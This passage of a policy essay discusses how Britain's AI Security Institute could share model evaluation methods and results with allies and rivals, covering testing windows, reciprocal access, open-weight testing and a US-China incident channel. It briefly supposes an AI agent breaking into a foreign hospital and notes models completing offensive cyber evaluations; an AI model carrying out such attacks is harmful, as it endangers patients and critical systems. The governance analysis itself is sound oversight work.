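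| Access through the company's computers | It can ask its own questions | Dangerous answers, if someone steals the login | The company and, in practice, its government |
| A copy of the model | It can study the model's internal workings | The whole model, permanently | The company and, in practice, its government |

In Zero Energy, for example, the design is a method, the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra captured its target is a summary result, and the record of each attack is a detailed result. A British hospital trust can use the summary to improve its defences without needing the attack records or the model itself.

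Governments can share test results across a border even when they can't share the model. If Britain had sent a private test to American officials in September, they could have run it on Mythos 5.1 and sent back the scores without the model leaving American control. Britain would have had to trust the Americans to run the test properly, report everything, and keep the questions from Anthropic. It could have checked part of this by including a few tasks that both institutes had already run on an older model and seeing whether the scores matched.

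Unlike sharing methods, sharing results requires someone to decide what to send, and the most alarming finding may be the one a government most wants to keep secret. The partners should therefore agree beforehand that certain findings, such as a model's ability to attack a common type of industrial controller, will always trigger a warning. The sender could name the equipment that needs attention without explaining the attack.

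Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia falls at the safer end of this range. AISI says the agreement covers good practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. Such an agreement is less valuable than one that includes models, but a third government has less reason to interfere with it.

### Cooperation between rivals

Sharing even a list of test questions can be risky between rival states. A good test for biological weapons shows the other side which steps are difficult, and a detailed result shows how far its competitor has progressed.

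*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025), judges topics by the risk that cooperation could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. Verification means ways of checking whether a state or company is keeping a promise, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for safety work.

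Both topics suit rivals because each side can benefit without trusting the other or seeing its models. But an inspector's equipment could be used for spying, and a country that helps design a verification system may learn how to cheat it. Publishing the designs lets outside experts look for such weaknesses.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute could act as an honest broker in this field because neither AI superpower controls it. They list verification among several neglected subjects it could take up with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. This work doesn't require early access to anyone's model. But Washington and Beijing would both have to see Britain as neutral, and the institute's dependence on American companies makes Beijing harder to convince.

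The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue. An incident channel is a sensible place to start. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital in the other, the first country's government could prevent retaliation by quickly sending a message that nobody ordered the attack, and the message would reveal almost nothing about the model. The channel will be of little use unless both sides also agree on what counts as an incident and who will answer messages at night.

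### Four ways to depend less on one government

The first option is an agreed testing window, with fixed dates for each government. Suppose a company finishes a model 30 days before release, American officials want 14 days with it, and the British test takes 21. If Britain can't start until the Americans finish, its report comes out five days after release. If the Americans get only a week's head start, Britain finishes on day 28, and both governments get most of what they want.

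The agreement could let Britain start automatically on day eight unless the White House gave a written reason for a longer delay. RUSI argues that a common access standard would also help companies, which now have to negotiate with governments one by one and can be pressed separately. However, the company would have to hold back a finished model for a month, and Washington would lose some of its freedom to refuse. Washington could also ignore the agreement in a crisis, so this option would make interruptions more visible but wouldn't end the dependence.

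**Reciprocal access** would give the United States something to lose if cooperation ended. Britain could offer its private test environments, its specialists' time and early warning of its findings, in exchange for early access to models. Britain has few frontier models of its own to trade. Google DeepMind is based in London and has a research agreement with the institute, but its parent company is American.

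But Britain would be reluctant to carry out its threat, because withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw in software that both countries use would put British users at risk too. A threat to withhold new test environments would be more believable, since the Americans would miss them and nobody needs them in an emergency. However, sharing an environment makes it more likely to leak, and governments with nothing to offer would be left out.

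Testers don't need permission from a company or a foreign government to test open-weight models. They can download a model, study its internal workings and repeat the test years later.

An institute that could test only open-weight models would warn of dangers months after they had arrived, because the AI Security Institute found that these models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, completed Zero Energy. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with similar abilities will appear between January and April 2027. Testing only open-weight models would also reveal nothing about the filters and monitoring that protect closed ones. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an institute relying on them would depend less on Washington but more on Chinese companies continuing to publish.

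The last option is to **publish methods**, so that whoever has access can run the test. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use the British institute's Inspect software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, so it has a good deal of experience to pass on. If Washington stopped British testing again, METR or an American university might be able to produce a comparable score on a model it had access to.

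Tests become less useful once they are published, so the institute would have to keep writing new ones, which takes staff away from testing. It could publish its scoring rules, its software and a set of retired tasks, and keep the current tasks private. An outside evaluator could then practise on the retired tasks and receive the current ones only when there is a model to test.

A government starting from scratch should probably begin with open-weight models and published methods, because nobody abroad can block their use. It can then train testers and build a record of useful results before it asks for a place in an American testing window. Britain already has both, so its most useful next step would be to put the October arrangement in writing, with dates and a named official on each side, while relations are good.
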